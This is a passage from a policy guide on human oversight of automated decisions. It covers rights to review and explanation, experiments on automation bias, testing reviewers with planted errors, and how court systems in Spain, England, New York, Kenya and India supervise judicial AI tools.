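An organisation that cannot afford 13 reviewers but cannot do without these checks can replace some scores with fixed rules, give reviewers a screen that gathers the evidence in one place, or use the system for fewer cases. It should not leave three people with 12,000 cases and tell regulators that a human reviews every decision.

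### Reviewing a decision when the person asks

People whose cases nobody reviewed can often demand a review afterwards. In the EU, this right depends on which Article 22 exception the organisation relies on. In the UK, Article 22C gives it to everyone subject to a solely automated significant decision. It requires organisations to tell people about the decision, let them put their case, provide human intervention on request and allow them to contest the result.

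The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026) distinguishes human *involvement*, which takes place while the organisation is making a decision, from human *intervention*, which comes after a solely automated decision. A good appeals process therefore does not make the original decision less automated.

The reviewer must meet almost the same standard, though. They need training, the authority to change the result, and access to all the data the system used. They must also consider any new evidence from the person affected by the decision. The organisation has one month to act on a request, and can take two more if the case is complex. Spot checks do not satisfy this right either, because the person affected has to be able to start the review.

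Nobody can contest a decision without knowing the reasons for it. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided on 27 February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union explained what explanation people can demand. A mobile phone company had relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet to refuse a customer a contract costing about €10 a month, and the customer wanted to know how Dun & Bradstreet had produced the result.

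The Court based its answer on Article 15 of the GDPR, which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. The company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, so a complex formula or a detailed description of every step of the calculation is not enough. The Court suggested that a company could tell the person how much different data would have changed the result.

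Dun & Bradstreet had also relied on trade secrets. The Court held that a company which believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs both sides' interests. National law cannot automatically exclude the right of access when a trade secret is involved.

If the claimant with the merged file receives a letter saying only that "an automated assessment identified an increased risk", she has nothing specific to dispute. If the letter instead says that her score was 82, mainly because the records show earnings from a second employer, and that it would have been 35 without them, she can reply that she has never worked there. The reviewer then knows where to look and may find the merged records within minutes.

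The ICO wants organisations to give this kind of explanation with the decision, without waiting for a request. A general description of the system in a privacy notice is not specific enough. Before an organisation automates a decision, it should check that it can say which factors mattered in a particular case, because its reviewers will need the same information.

Organisations should also count how often these reviews change the result. The ICO regards frequent changes as a possible sign that the system is faulty. A low number of requests is harder to interpret, because most people never ask. ProPublica reported that Cigna, in an internal document, expected only 5% of patients to appeal against a PxDx refusal. If the same share of 2,000 refused claimants asked for a review, a person would look at 100 cases, and the other 1,900 would depend on the software being right.

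A review can also come too late to help. A claimant who waits a month for the office to correct her file may already have missed a rent payment. The office should keep paying her until the reviewer decides, where it can safely do so. It should also give the request to someone who took no part in the first decision, since a caseworker who suspended a payment may find it awkward to admit that she overlooked a conflicting date of birth in the file.

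## Testing whether oversight works

A reviewer may have enough time, full authority and the whole file on screen, and still approve a wrong result. In experiments, some people who check AI recommendations follow wrong advice, while others reject advice that would have helped them. An organisation therefore cannot tell from its procedures whether its reviewers catch errors, and has to test them.

### The Commission's study of hiring and lending

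The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house research service, examined whether human oversight prevents discrimination. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany, followed by interviews and workshops.

To get applicants whose performance they could measure, the researchers recruited 528 members of the public for two tasks. Participants added up sets of four numbers for five minutes, as a stand-in for doing a job. They also received money to invest and decided how much of the proceeds to return, as a stand-in for repaying a loan. The researchers then trained AI models to predict the results. Their conference paper, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, describes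 "generic" models that used gender, nationality, age, education, income and an interview score, and "fair" models that left out gender and nationality. The generic models strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

Each professional then chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. A group of 460 decided alone, 474 saw recommendations from a fair model, and 477 saw them from a generic one. Their pay depended on how one of their chosen applicants had performed. The researchers warned the group using the generic model that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

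Despite the warning, these professionals followed the generic model as readily as others followed the fair one. Professionals who decided alone favoured women and Germans. The fair model removed the preference for women but not the nationality bias. Those who used the generic model discriminated against women and Italians. Human oversight did not stop the model's bias from affecting the final choices.

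Yet even when a model clearly preferred one applicant, they chose that person only about 55% of the time, although most would have earned more by always following the advice. Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias. The two findings are compatible because advice that changes only a few choices in every hundred can still disadvantage women overall if the changes are always in the same direction.

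In interviews with 13 of the professionals, participants said they represented their employer's view and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override a recommendation.

Adding up numbers is a poor substitute for a real job, and the professionals saw only six characteristics of each applicant, so they had little evidence for correcting a model. The experiment is therefore better evidence about bias than about whether reviewers spot factual mistakes. Its results mean that an employer has to compare outcomes for different groups after its staff have made their choices, as well as test the software for fairness. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in a study from the Danish job site Jobindex and the IT University of Copenhagen, note that comparisons of human, AI and combined decisions remain scarce.

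### Judges, debt claims and medical scans

Some American judges see a computer-generated risk score when they decide whether to release a defendant before trial. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews the first randomised field trial of such a score, which had a sample of 1,891. Judges who received the score followed its recommendation 70% of the time. Decisions made with the score led to about as many errors as decisions made without it, both in releasing people who reoffended and in restricting people who would not have reoffended.

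Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the available evidence does not suggest over-reliance by judges. But an average can hide differences between judges. In another study they review, of 62 judges, some improved on the algorithm by overriding it and others did worse. Those who did worse were more likely to jail defendants with an out-of-state address, a weak predictor of misconduct.

The design of a trial can also affect how much judges rely on a score. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) models a judge who responds more to recommendations after seeing them in a larger share of cases. If this is right, a pilot that shows scores for half the files will underestimate how much staff rely on them after a full launch.

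AI was more helpful in a study of default judgments, which courts can issue when a defendant does not respond to a claim. Someone has to check that the creditor's documents meet the legal requirements. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people using an AI assistant that cited its sources were 5.3 percentage points more accurate, spent over 25% less time on each requirement, and made 48% fewer errors about the debtor's address. They generally made fewer false findings, with no evidence that they overlooked more true ones.

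A plausible reason for the difference is that a reviewer can check an address against a document, but nobody can look up whether a defendant will reoffend. Similarly, the caseworker in the benefits office can verify a date of birth in a merged file much more easily than a prediction that the claimant is dishonest.

Medical experiments show how strongly a wrong suggestion can mislead experts. In a 2023 study, 40 clinicians looked for torn knee ligaments on MRI scans. Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, reports that automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance. Overall, the clinicians still diagnosed more accurately with the AI than without it.

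Another 2023 experiment, which *Augmentation or erosion?* reviews, tested 27 radiologists on 50 mammograms. A simulated AI system suggested a category for each one. Its suggestions were correct for the first ten, to build trust, and wrong for 12 of the next 40. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The system's error rate was unusually high, so hospitals should not expect the same figures in practice. But the result is a reason not to assume that expert overseers are immune to wrong suggestions.

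Explanations do not reliably solve the problem. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) reports a benefit in an experiment on parole decisions. But the EDPS cites a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants less accurately when a wrong recommendation came with a simple explanation. An organisation that adds explanations should therefore test them on wrong outputs as well as right ones.

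### Twelve assumptions to check

In its 2025 paper on human oversight, the EDPS lists 12 flawed assumptions about the technology, the people and how the two interact. The table gives the EDPS's example for each and adds a check an organisation could make.

| Flawed assumption | What happened | A possible check |
|---|---|---|
| The system will meet only expected conditions | A Tesla on autopilot missed a white truck against a bright sky in 2016 | Run unusual and incomplete files |
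| It will pass difficult cases to a person | Babylon Health's symptom checker failed to detect some serious conditions | Submit unclear cases and count the handovers |
| Automation does not affect human judgement | Wrong suggestions misled radiologists reading mammograms | Record staff decisions before and after they see the output |
| Human supervision means that decisions are not automated | Police in Durham frequently followed a tool's reoffending score | Read the reasons staff give when they agree |
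| Overseers have authority | Ofqual's advisers could not change its grading algorithm | Ask an overseer to reverse a result |
| People and machines work better together | Boeing 737 MAX pilots struggled to override an automated system | Compare staff alone, the system alone and both together |
| Overseers have the means to override | Polish job centre advisers had too much work, and some managers discouraged overrides | Time an override from start to finish |
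| Explanations improve oversight | Simple explanations accompanied worse antidepressant choices | Test wrong outputs with and without explanations |
| Oversight makes up for a poor system | Many doctors lacked the time or knowledge to challenge IBM's cancer treatment tool | Measure the system's errors before adding reviewers |
| Overseers know what to do | Basque police and judges often lacked training in a domestic violence score | Ask staff what should make them intervene |
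| Overseers are able to do it | An Uber safety driver was watching television when the car killed a pedestrian in 2018 | Test attention late in a shift |
| Overseers have suitable intentions | Staff in Australia's Robodebt scheme worked to targets that rewarded issuing debt notices | Compare staff targets with the purpose of the review |

These are examples of failure, so they do not show how often each assumption is wrong. They are most useful before launch, when the organisation can still change the system or the job. Checking staff targets takes an afternoon and needs no experiment.

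### Do oversight rules protect flawed systems?

If people often fail to catch errors, a law that requires human oversight could do harm by making a bad system look safe, as the American scholar Ben Green argued in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Green argues that such policies assume people can oversee algorithms effectively, and that the evidence does not support this assumption. An agency can then adopt a flawed system, point to its human reviewers as a safeguard and avoid responsibility for the harm. *Humanwashing*, by Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), quotes Green's statement that these policies "legitimize the use of flawed and unaccountable algorithms in government".

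Wilson and colleagues support this with a review of more than a hundred studies. On average, people and AI together performed worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination did worse in tasks that involved making decisions and better in tasks that involved creating something. It tended to help where people were better than the AI and to hurt where the AI was better. The comparison is demanding, since a caseworker with AI could outperform a caseworker alone and still do worse than the AI alone. But the findings undermine the claim that adding a person always improves the result.

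Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025), in *Better together?*, defend human oversight but accept that reviewers may rely too heavily on a system or lack the time and knowledge to challenge it. They give three reasons to keep oversight: people can correct some errors and biases, a person can bear moral and legal responsibility where a machine cannot, and people can respond with empathy, as when a teacher learns that a failing student is caring for siblings and extends a deadline.

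The strength of these reasons depends on the conditions in which people work. A reviewer who has two minutes for each file will rarely learn about anyone's siblings, and it is unfair to hold someone responsible for errors they could not have seen. Corrêa and colleagues recognise part of the problem when they criticise the AI Act for lacking provisions on organisational oversight.

Another reply is to make organisations prove that their oversight works. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* points out that British child welfare experts have corrected wrong algorithmic advice. But it describes an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after being told how the algorithm worked. The article argues that the law should require tests because oversight succeeds in some settings and fails in others.

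Green proposes institutional review before deployment. An agency would have to justify using the algorithm at all and provide evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review the justification and evidence before the agency could adopt the algorithm. The EDPS presents a similar proposal by the legal scholar Johann Laux, in which organisations would justify each deployment in a detailed report and publish the results of tests on their human oversight.

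The AI Act's fundamental rights impact assessment requires a description of human oversight but no evidence that overseers catch errors. A deployer can add that evidence voluntarily, and should also name someone who can refuse the launch. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a study of AI in public services, recommends recording who justifies an assessment, who can scrutinise it and what triggers action. It notes that the same public body may both justify and scrutinise an assessment, in which case an outside reviewer would be valuable.

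Green's critique is a strong reason not to use a poor system just because a human oversees it, but a weaker reason to remove the reviewers, who may still catch some errors. Staff may be more careful in a trial before deployment than after a year of routine work, so an organisation needs to test again once the system is in use.

### Planting errors

The most direct test is to put known errors into reviewers' work and count how many they catch. X-ray screening uses this method, called Threat Image Projection. The EDPS explains that software adds realistic images of fictional threats at unpredictable intervals and immediately shows the operator whether they found each one. People become less vigilant over time when errors are rare, so the test also helps them stay alert.

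The benefits office could test its fraud score as follows:

1. Experienced staff choose the kinds of error that matter, such as merged records or out-of-date income, and write down the correct decision for each test file.
2. The office builds the files around invented claimants and makes sure that no decision on them can trigger a real payment or suspension.
3. It tells reviewers that it runs such tests, but not when or in which files.
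4. It spreads the files thinly through ordinary work. Sixty among 12,000 cases make up only 0.5% of the total, so reviewers have little reason to be more suspicious than usual.
5. It records each decision and shows reviewers what they missed.

Test files should enter the process where real files do. If the software sends reviewers only the results it marks as uncertain, they never see the errors it marks as confident. Handing test files straight to reviewers would hide this weakness. *Beyond accuracy* argues more generally that oversight depends on which outputs reach reviewers as well as on their competence.

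The person who collects the input data can also affect an AI's accuracy. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* describes an experiment in which 20 operators scanned the same five patients with ultrasound. The AI's accuracy ranged from 40% to 100% depending on the operator.

Suppose reviewers catch 33 of 60 planted errors. Their detection rate is 55%, but the sample is small, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 42% to 67%. The office could narrow the margin to about five percentage points either way with around 380 planted errors, collected over several months. Results for individuals are much less certain: a reviewer who catches 11 of 20 also scores 55%, but the interval runs from about 34% to 74%, which is too wide for ranking staff or judging their performance.

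Testing reviewers with and without the AI's output can help show why they miss errors, which a detection rate alone cannot. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025), nine radiologists read 20 scans both with and without AI, at least four weeks apart. In half the cases, the AI had marked at least one aneurysm that was not there. The benefits office could likewise show staff some test files without a score. If staff catch 80% of the errors without the score but 55% with it, the score is misleading them, whereas if they catch 55% either way, the errors are hard to see.

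Planted errors work best when everyone agrees on the right answer. There is only one correct date of birth, but people may disagree about whether a shortlist is fair. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) argues that this kind of disagreement makes it difficult to tell whether a system has unduly influenced an overseer. An employer can avoid part of the difficulty by giving reviewers two applications identical except for the applicant's gender or nationality. If they consistently prefer one version, there is a problem, even if nobody can say which applicant should have got the job.

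### What the override rate hides

Many organisations rely on the override rate, the share of outputs that reviewers change or reject, because they can read it from their logs. Two offices with the same rate can get very different results.

Suppose reviewers check 12,000 outputs, of which 5%, or 600, are wrong. If they catch 55% of the errors, as in the planted-error test, they correct 330 and miss 270. If they also wrongly change 2% of the 11,400 correct outputs, they add 228 new errors. That leaves 498 errors, only 102 fewer than with no review.

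The reviewers made 558 changes, an override rate of 4.65%. The second column of figures shows a much better team with the same rate, so the rate alone doesn't show how well reviewers catch errors. A manager who knows that about 5% of outputs are wrong might still conclude from it that the reviewers are catching nearly all of them.

| | This office | A better office |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs from the system | 600 | 600 |
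| Errors caught | 330 | 540 |
| Correct outputs wrongly changed | 228 | 18 |
| Override rate | 4.65% | 4.65% |
| Errors remaining | 498 | 78 |

The first office is also close to the point where review does more harm than good. If its reviewers wrongly changed 3% of correct outputs instead of 2%, they would add 342 errors and remove 330. Measuring such a small percentage accurately takes many cases. Even if experts rechecked 1,000 correct outputs and found 20 wrong changes, the 95% interval would be about 1.3% to 3.1%, so the office could not be sure that its review was helping.

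Neither a high nor a low override rate proves that oversight is good. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) therefore recommends combining correction rates with qualitative reviews of cases. An audit of VioGén, a Spanish system for assessing the risk of domestic violence, found that police followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. The EDPS treats this as a reason to ask whether officers exercised their own judgement.

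An organisation should have experts recheck random samples of the outputs reviewers changed and of those they accepted. In the first office, about 41% of the changes would be wrong. A sample of 200 accepted outputs would contain about five errors.

For work that is not urgent, *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* suggests recording the clinician's first decision, the AI's result and the final decision. Other organisations can do the same. The record shows how often the system helped and how often it turned a right decision into a wrong one.

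Outcomes provide another check, but only for some decisions. A bank learns whether the borrowers it accepted repay their loans, but not whether the people it refused would have. Courts have the same problem with defendants they keep in jail. Planted errors are especially useful when the outcome can't be observed, because the organisation knows the right answer in advance.

### Retraining, redesign or withdrawal

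The AI Act sets no minimum detection rate, so the accountable owner should set one before the test, along with limits for wrong changes and for differences between groups. Choosing these afterwards makes it too easy to accept any result.

The organisation should **retrain** reviewers who miss errors that their colleagues catch in the same conditions. According to the EDPS, seeing a system's failures during training can reduce automation bias. HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* describes a University of Washington hiring experiment in which bias fell by 13% when participants first took a test for subconscious bias. That is a modest gain, and people do not always learn from explanations or experience, so the organisation should test reviewers again a few weeks later with different errors. If they have not improved, a second course is unlikely to help.

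The process needs **redesigning** when most reviewers miss the same kind of error, or catch it only when they cannot see the system's output. The office could show the conflicting records side by side, ask for the reviewer's judgement before revealing the score, or reduce the number of cases, using the staffing calculation described earlier. It could also hide outputs that are likely to be wrong, though staff would then have to decide those cases without help, which takes longer. Brown, Wrenn and colleagues (2026), in *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions can improve human-artificial intelligence*, explore this approach in health care, where clinicians may rely too heavily on predictions that are less accurate for some groups of patients.

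**Withdrawal** is right if staff would do better without the system. Suppose experienced caseworkers who never saw a score would make 400 errors in the same 12,000 cases. The office's 498 errors are fewer than the system's 600 but more than the staff's 400. Even at the top of the confidence interval, with 67% of errors caught, 426 would remain. Withdrawal is also right, even when the average result is good, if discrimination persists after a redesign or if reviewers keep missing errors that could cause severe and irreversible harm.

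Some results require action before anyone has chosen between these options. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) describes software that evaluates job interviews from transcripts, where the transcription makes more errors for certain applicants. The person handling an application ignores the software's evaluation and judges the applicant independently. Those who oversee the system as a whole warn their colleagues and stop the evaluation module, and compliance staff can propose a fix. Similarly, if the benefits office finds that its reviewers miss most merged records, it should stop using scores for the affected claimants that day, even if a redesign will take months.

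## Assigning supervision inside a court

A court that uses AI needs two layers of supervision. The judge answers for each decision, including any part that began as a machine's summary or draft. Someone else has to answer for the tool, which means deciding whether judges may use it, watching how well it works across many cases and switching it off if it fails.

The judge hearing a case and a court-wide supervisor cannot do each other's jobs. Suppose 40 judges each request 10 AI-generated case summaries a month, and 2% of the summaries leave out an important fact. The court gets eight faulty summaries a month, but each judge sees one only about every five months and may dismiss it as a one-off. A supervisor who collects reports from all 40 judges would see the problem within weeks, but could not correct the judgments, because only the judge hearing a case may decide it.

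Many courts already have AI to supervise. The European Commission for the Efficiency of Justice (CEPEJ) is part of the Council of Europe, the human rights organisation to which almost all European states belong. It surveyed member states in October 2025. CEPEJ's *Guidelines on the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Courts* (2025) reports that 46% of the 33 states that replied had generative AI in their courts. Most of these used standard products such as Microsoft Copilot or ChatGPT, and about half had tools built or adapted for courts.

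### What a supervisor may not do to a judge

*Non-delegation* is the rule that a judge may not hand the task of deciding a case to another person or a machine. New York's interim AI policy bars judges from delegating decisions to "any other person or entity" (New York State Unified Court System, *Chief Administrative Judge Zayas Unveils Policy for AI Use*, 2025). CEPEJ similarly reserves decisions, legal reasoning and the assessment of evidence for judges. The Philippine Supreme Court adopted a framework with the same principle in February 2026, according to the Daily Tribune's *Supreme Court sets rules on AI use in Judiciary* (2026).

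The rule covers people as well as machines, so a judge cannot delegate the review of an AI draft to a clerk. The clerk may check that the cited cases exist and contain the quoted words, but the judge still has to read the draft and decide whether those cases settle the dispute.

*Judicial independence* means that judges decide cases free from outside pressure, whether from the government, the parties or more senior judges (except through an appeal). This independence limits what the second layer can do. Under the CEPEJ guidelines, a court, unlike an employer, cannot require its judges to use a system or question those who keep rejecting its output. The guidelines also provide that AI output never binds a judge and that judges may opt out of receiving suggestions.

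Judges do not have to justify departing from an AI recommendation. A benefits office should have its caseworkers record a short reason for every override, but a judge already gives reasons for the judgment, which the parties and the appeal court can read. Requiring a second explanation for whoever runs the software would treat the AI's recommendation as the default.

A court can count how often judges rewrite AI drafts, because heavy rewriting may mean that the tool is poor. Judges may feel pressed to accept more drafts if the court publishes each judge's figure or the court president raises it at an appraisal, so the tool's supervisor should see totals rather than individual figures. Judges' prompts are even more sensitive because they can reveal what a judge was thinking before the judgment. The supervisor should not read prompts from a pending case without the judge's agreement.

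Independence also affects who should employ the supervisor. In many countries the justice ministry buys the courts' computers, even though the government is a party to many of their cases. Il Sole 24 Ore's *Justice* reports that Italy's Ministry of Justice ran a trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot, and the judges' governing council then considered the results and issued recommendations. Judges should decide whether a tool is fit for judicial work, though a ministry can run the servers.

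The supervisor still has considerable power and can refuse a tool, restrict it to certain tasks, require training and suspend it for everyone. Provided that judges can do their work without the tool, the supervisor can do all of this without directing how a judge decides a case.

### Spain's Instruction 2/2026

Spain has some of the most detailed rules. The General Council of the Judiciary, which governs Spanish judges, adopted them on 28 January 2026, and they took effect two days later. The council issued the rules, Consejo General del Poder Judicial's *Instrucción 2/2026, sobre la utilización de sistemas de inteligencia artificial* (2026), in response to work by the public bodies that run the justice system. These bodies were building tools to draft judgments, including one for the commercial courts, and the council's own documentation centre was helping with some of these tools. A decree-law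 of 2023 already provided that such a draft is not a decision until the competent authority validates it.

For judicial work, judges may use only AI systems that the justice administrations or the council supply. They may use these systems to find law, organise case documents, and prepare summaries or internal working notes. They may not use them to profile people, predict behaviour or assess risk unless the law expressly allows it.

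Judges may use other tools, such as a public chatbot, for preparation or study, but only with publicly available information. For example, they may use one to translate a foreign law article.

The instruction bars judges from entering case data in other tools. It defines "judicial data" as all the information in proceedings that a judge can access through the job, whether or not it identifies anyone, so removing the names from a witness statement does not make it safe to paste into a chatbot. A judge who types in the facts of a pending dispute as a hypothetical question is probably breaking the rule too.

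A system may generate a draft judgment only if the judge wants one, and the judge must be able to change all of it. A court's administration therefore cannot put a machine's draft in every file before the judge opens it. This precaution is sensible because wrong suggestions strongly misled even experienced radiologists in the mammogram experiment. However, the instruction does not require judges to form their own view first, so a judge may still request a draft before reading the file.

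One paragraph of the CEPEJ guidelines takes the opposite approach. To ensure consistency, it says judges should not have to activate a system themselves and procedural law should determine when it is used. This fits poorly with the right to opt out in the same guidelines. Under the Spanish rule, one litigant's judgment may start from an AI draft while another's does not, even in the same court. That unevenness is a smaller risk than giving every judge a proposed answer before they have thought about the case. A legislature could still list the types of case in which judges may request a draft.

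The Consejo General del Poder Judicial does not define "personal, complete and critical" review, but the ordinary meaning of these words is demanding. A *personal* review cannot be left to a clerk. A *complete* review covers the account of the facts as well as the result. *Critical* implies that the judge looks for reasons to reject the draft.

The instruction doesn't limit how many drafts a judge may receive. If a judge receives 30 a week and each takes 40 minutes to review properly, the reviews take 20 hours a week. A court administration that introduces the tool to clear a backlog, and raises judges' caseloads accordingly, could make complete review impossible without breaking the instruction.

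The instruction also provides that AI drafts never count as automated decisions. This is true if judges follow the instruction, but a national judicial council cannot use its own definition to settle how EU data protection law classifies a decision. In SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice looked at how strongly the decision-maker relied on a credit score. If judges signed almost every draft unread, a litigant could use similar reasoning to argue that the drafts were automated decisions.

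The judge has full and exclusive responsibility for the decision, however much the system contributed. This gives the litigant one person who answers for the judgment. A judge who breaks the instruction may face liability under the law that governs the judiciary. Suppliers should not use the rule as an excuse, because it covers judicial decisions and does not make judges responsible for the quality of software they did not choose.

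The council audits the systems that the administrations supply to judges and controls their quality. Under a 2024 national policy, this involves collecting data on how the systems perform and looking for bias, errors and unwanted behaviour.

The instruction does not provide for an audit of the systems that the council itself supplies. The council could therefore end up checking its own work, or that of its documentation centre. It would do well to bring in outside auditors for those systems.

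The instruction has other gaps in its second layer. It names no person or office to receive reports of faulty output, sets no timetable for audits and does not require judges to tell the parties about AI use. Training is available but optional.

### How other courts divide the work

In England and Wales, a named judge, Sir Colin Birss, heads the second layer as lead judge for AI. In October 2026 he issued the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, which addresses the senior judges who work with the courts service and the Ministry of Justice on adopting AI. He chairs a steering group that assesses each new product or use before it can proceed and provides a route for escalating concerns, according to Scottish Legal News' *England*. Approved tools must keep data in the UK and have web access switched off.

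Rose (2026) reports in *Judiciary to take "cautious but positive" approach to AI use* that individual judges remain accountable for all AI output they use. Guidance from October 2025 applies to clerks and judicial assistants as well as judges, and sets out where they should report private information they have accidentally entered into a public tool, according to Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025).

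The arrangement will face a harder test in the criminal courts. Scottish Legal News reports that the Ministry of Justice plans to try out AI assistants that analyse case material for Crown Court judges, do legal research and identify cases ready for trial. The state prosecutes most of those cases, so it matters that the judge-led group can refuse a tool the ministry wants. Because the lead judge also promotes the adoption of AI, it would help to publish the results of pilots so that outsiders can check the group's decisions.

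In New York, the court system's technology division approves AI products and keeps a list of those permitted. Approval means only that a product is technologically safe. A judge or supervisor may still forbid their own staff to use it for a particular task. Everyone must complete a training course before using generative AI for court work.

The New York State Unified Court System policy originally included the free version of ChatGPT in its list of approved AI tools. Staff may not upload court filings to it, even public ones, because a court might later seal the record. Questions about judicial ethics go to an advisory committee, but the policy has no procedure for reporting wrong output. A judge who spots an invented citation must correct it, but does not have to tell anyone else who uses the tool.

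**California** leaves supervision arrangements to each court. Rule 10.430 of the California Rules of Court required every court that did not ban generative AI to adopt a policy by 15 December 2025. The policy must protect confidential information and require users to check the output. It covers court staff, and judges when they are not deciding cases. A separate, non-binding standard covers judges' work on cases. The rule creates no statewide body to approve tools, so a litigant has to check the local policy to find out who approves them.

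**Kenya** has the clearest written division of supervisory duties, set out in the Judiciary of Kenya's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy*, though it is uncertain whether the judiciary has formally adopted it. The policy requires an AI Governance Committee to approve every system before deployment. Tools that help interpret law, review evidence or predict outcomes also need authorisation from the Judicial Service Commission or the Chief Registrar. The policy also has staff log and investigate every incident, from system errors to ethical breaches, and report the findings to the committee.

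Kenya's impact assessment form has fields for the name and contact details of a project lead, and for a person responsible for reducing each risk. This matters because the committee already oversees the courts' case management software, so it cannot watch a tool every day. The form also mistakenly lists "human-out-of-the-loop" as one of three oversight models, although the policy requires officers to keep exclusive control of final decisions.

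**India** has no single rule to compare, because its High Courts supervise the lower courts in their own states. The High Court of Kerala issued a policy for its district courts in July 2025. The policy allows only tools approved by the High Court or the Supreme Court, and each court must record every use. Users report errors to the principal district court, which passes them to the High Court's IT department. The Africa Judges and Jurists Forum's *India and Kenya Lead the Way* presents the two countries' recent work as a source of lessons for African judiciaries.

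| Court system | Who approves tools | Who monitors them | Who takes incident reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spain | Justice administrations or the judicial council, as suppliers | Judicial council | Nobody named in the instruction |
| England and Wales | Steering group chaired by the lead judge for AI | The same group | The steering group for concerns; a separate route for data incidents |
| New York | Technology division | Nobody named for output; each user checks their own | Nobody named for faulty output |
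| California | Each court decides | Each court decides | Each court decides |
| Kenya | AI Governance Committee, with further authorisation for high-risk tools | The same committee | The same committee, after investigation |
| Kerala, India | High Court or Supreme Court | Each court records its use | Principal district court, then the High Court's IT department |

The easiest improvements for a court are in the last column. Without reports from users, the body that approved a tool may be the last to learn that it fails. A monitored email address and a rule that users report wrong output within a day would fill the gaps in Spain and New York.

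### Data protection without the usual regulator

The GDPR applies to courts, but two of its normal safeguards don't cover their judicial work. Article 37 requires public authorities to appoint a data protection officer, "except for courts acting in their judicial capacity". Article 55 bars ordinary data protection authorities from supervising what courts do in that capacity. A regulator that could demand a judge's files in the middle of a case might influence the result or appear to influence it.

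The exemption is broad. In March 2022, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a Dutch court was doing judicial work when it let a journalist see documents from a case, so the Dutch data protection authority could not supervise the disclosure. The exemption does not cover staff payroll or recruitment, for which a court still needs a DPO and answers to the ordinary regulator.

The ordinary regulator can investigate a court manager's use of an AI assistant to sort job applications, but not a judge's use of the same assistant to summarise witness statements. A court should therefore record which tasks each tool performs and keep administrative data separate from judicial data.

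The GDPR's preamble suggests that states have bodies within the justice system supervise judicial work. Spain uses a data protection directorate inside its judicial council, and in Ireland the Chief Justice assigns a judge to the task. England and Wales has a Judicial Data Protection Panel. British law keeps the Information Commissioner out of judicial work, much as the GDPR does.

These substitutes replace the regulator but not the DPO. Courts are not exempt from data protection impact assessments, so somebody still has to advise on them. A court can voluntarily appoint a DPO for its judicial work or ask the judicial supervisor for advice. Appointing a DPO is better, because a supervisor who helped design the processing would later have to examine complaints about it.

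The Consejo General del Poder Judicial also allows judges to put personal data into an official AI system only where this is strictly necessary for the task, and it forbids mass processing of case data. It requires the systems to make every operation traceable and to prevent anyone from reusing the data for another purpose. The supplier's contract should include the ban on reuse, since judges cannot check what a supplier does with their files.

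### Judicial tools under the AI Act

Point 8(a) of Annex III of the EU AI Act lists as high-risk AI systems that help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to specific facts. It also covers similar tools in alternative dispute resolution, such as arbitration. A system that drafts judgments clearly falls under this point, even though a judge has the final word.

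The Act's preamble excludes purely ancillary administrative work, such as anonymising judgments, from the high-risk category. New Law Journal's *Chancellor sets out AI use on the Bench* (2026) reports that English judges write their judgments as usual, then use an AI tool to suggest what to remove to anonymise them. An EU court could do the same without using a high-risk system.

Search tools are harder to classify. Researching the law is part of the definition, but under the European Commission's draft guidelines, supplying a caseworker with the relevant legal provisions is a preparatory task. A supplier might claim the exemption for preparatory tasks for a tool that finds judgments containing certain words. The claim would be much weaker for a tool that reads the claimant's arguments and proposes the precedents that should decide the case.

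Once the high-risk rules apply, the deployer must assign human overseers, but in a court it may be unclear who the deployer is. If a ministry supplies the tool and judges use it, each could say the other is responsible. Treating the ministry as the deployer would also mean the government appoints the people who oversee judges' tools. The court and the ministry should agree in writing who the deployer is before launch, and leave the appointments to the court or the judicial council.

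Article 74 requires member states to choose their data protection authority, or another body that meets the same conditions of independence, to enforce the Act against suppliers and users of court tools. Under the same article, enforcement may not affect judicial independence or interfere with courts' judicial work.

Data protection authorities have investigators and are independent of government. But supervising a court's AI systems would bring them close to the judicial work that the GDPR keeps them out of. For example, an investigator checking whether a drafting tool misleads judges may want to compare its drafts with the final judgments.

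Spain's judicial council asked for the role in October 2024 to protect judicial independence. A draft law the Spanish government approved in March 2025 would give it to the council's data protection directorate, which would supervise judicial tools under point 8(a) and biometric systems used in the administration of justice. The council still described the law as a draft in January 2026, so Spanish courts should check the final version.

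The objection to the Spanish plan is that it would give one institution too many roles. The council supplies some AI systems, audits others and governs the judges who use them. If it also enforced the Act, a supplier or litigant might doubt that it would impose penalties over a tool its own staff had helped to build. Placing enforcement in a separate directorate only partly solves this problem.

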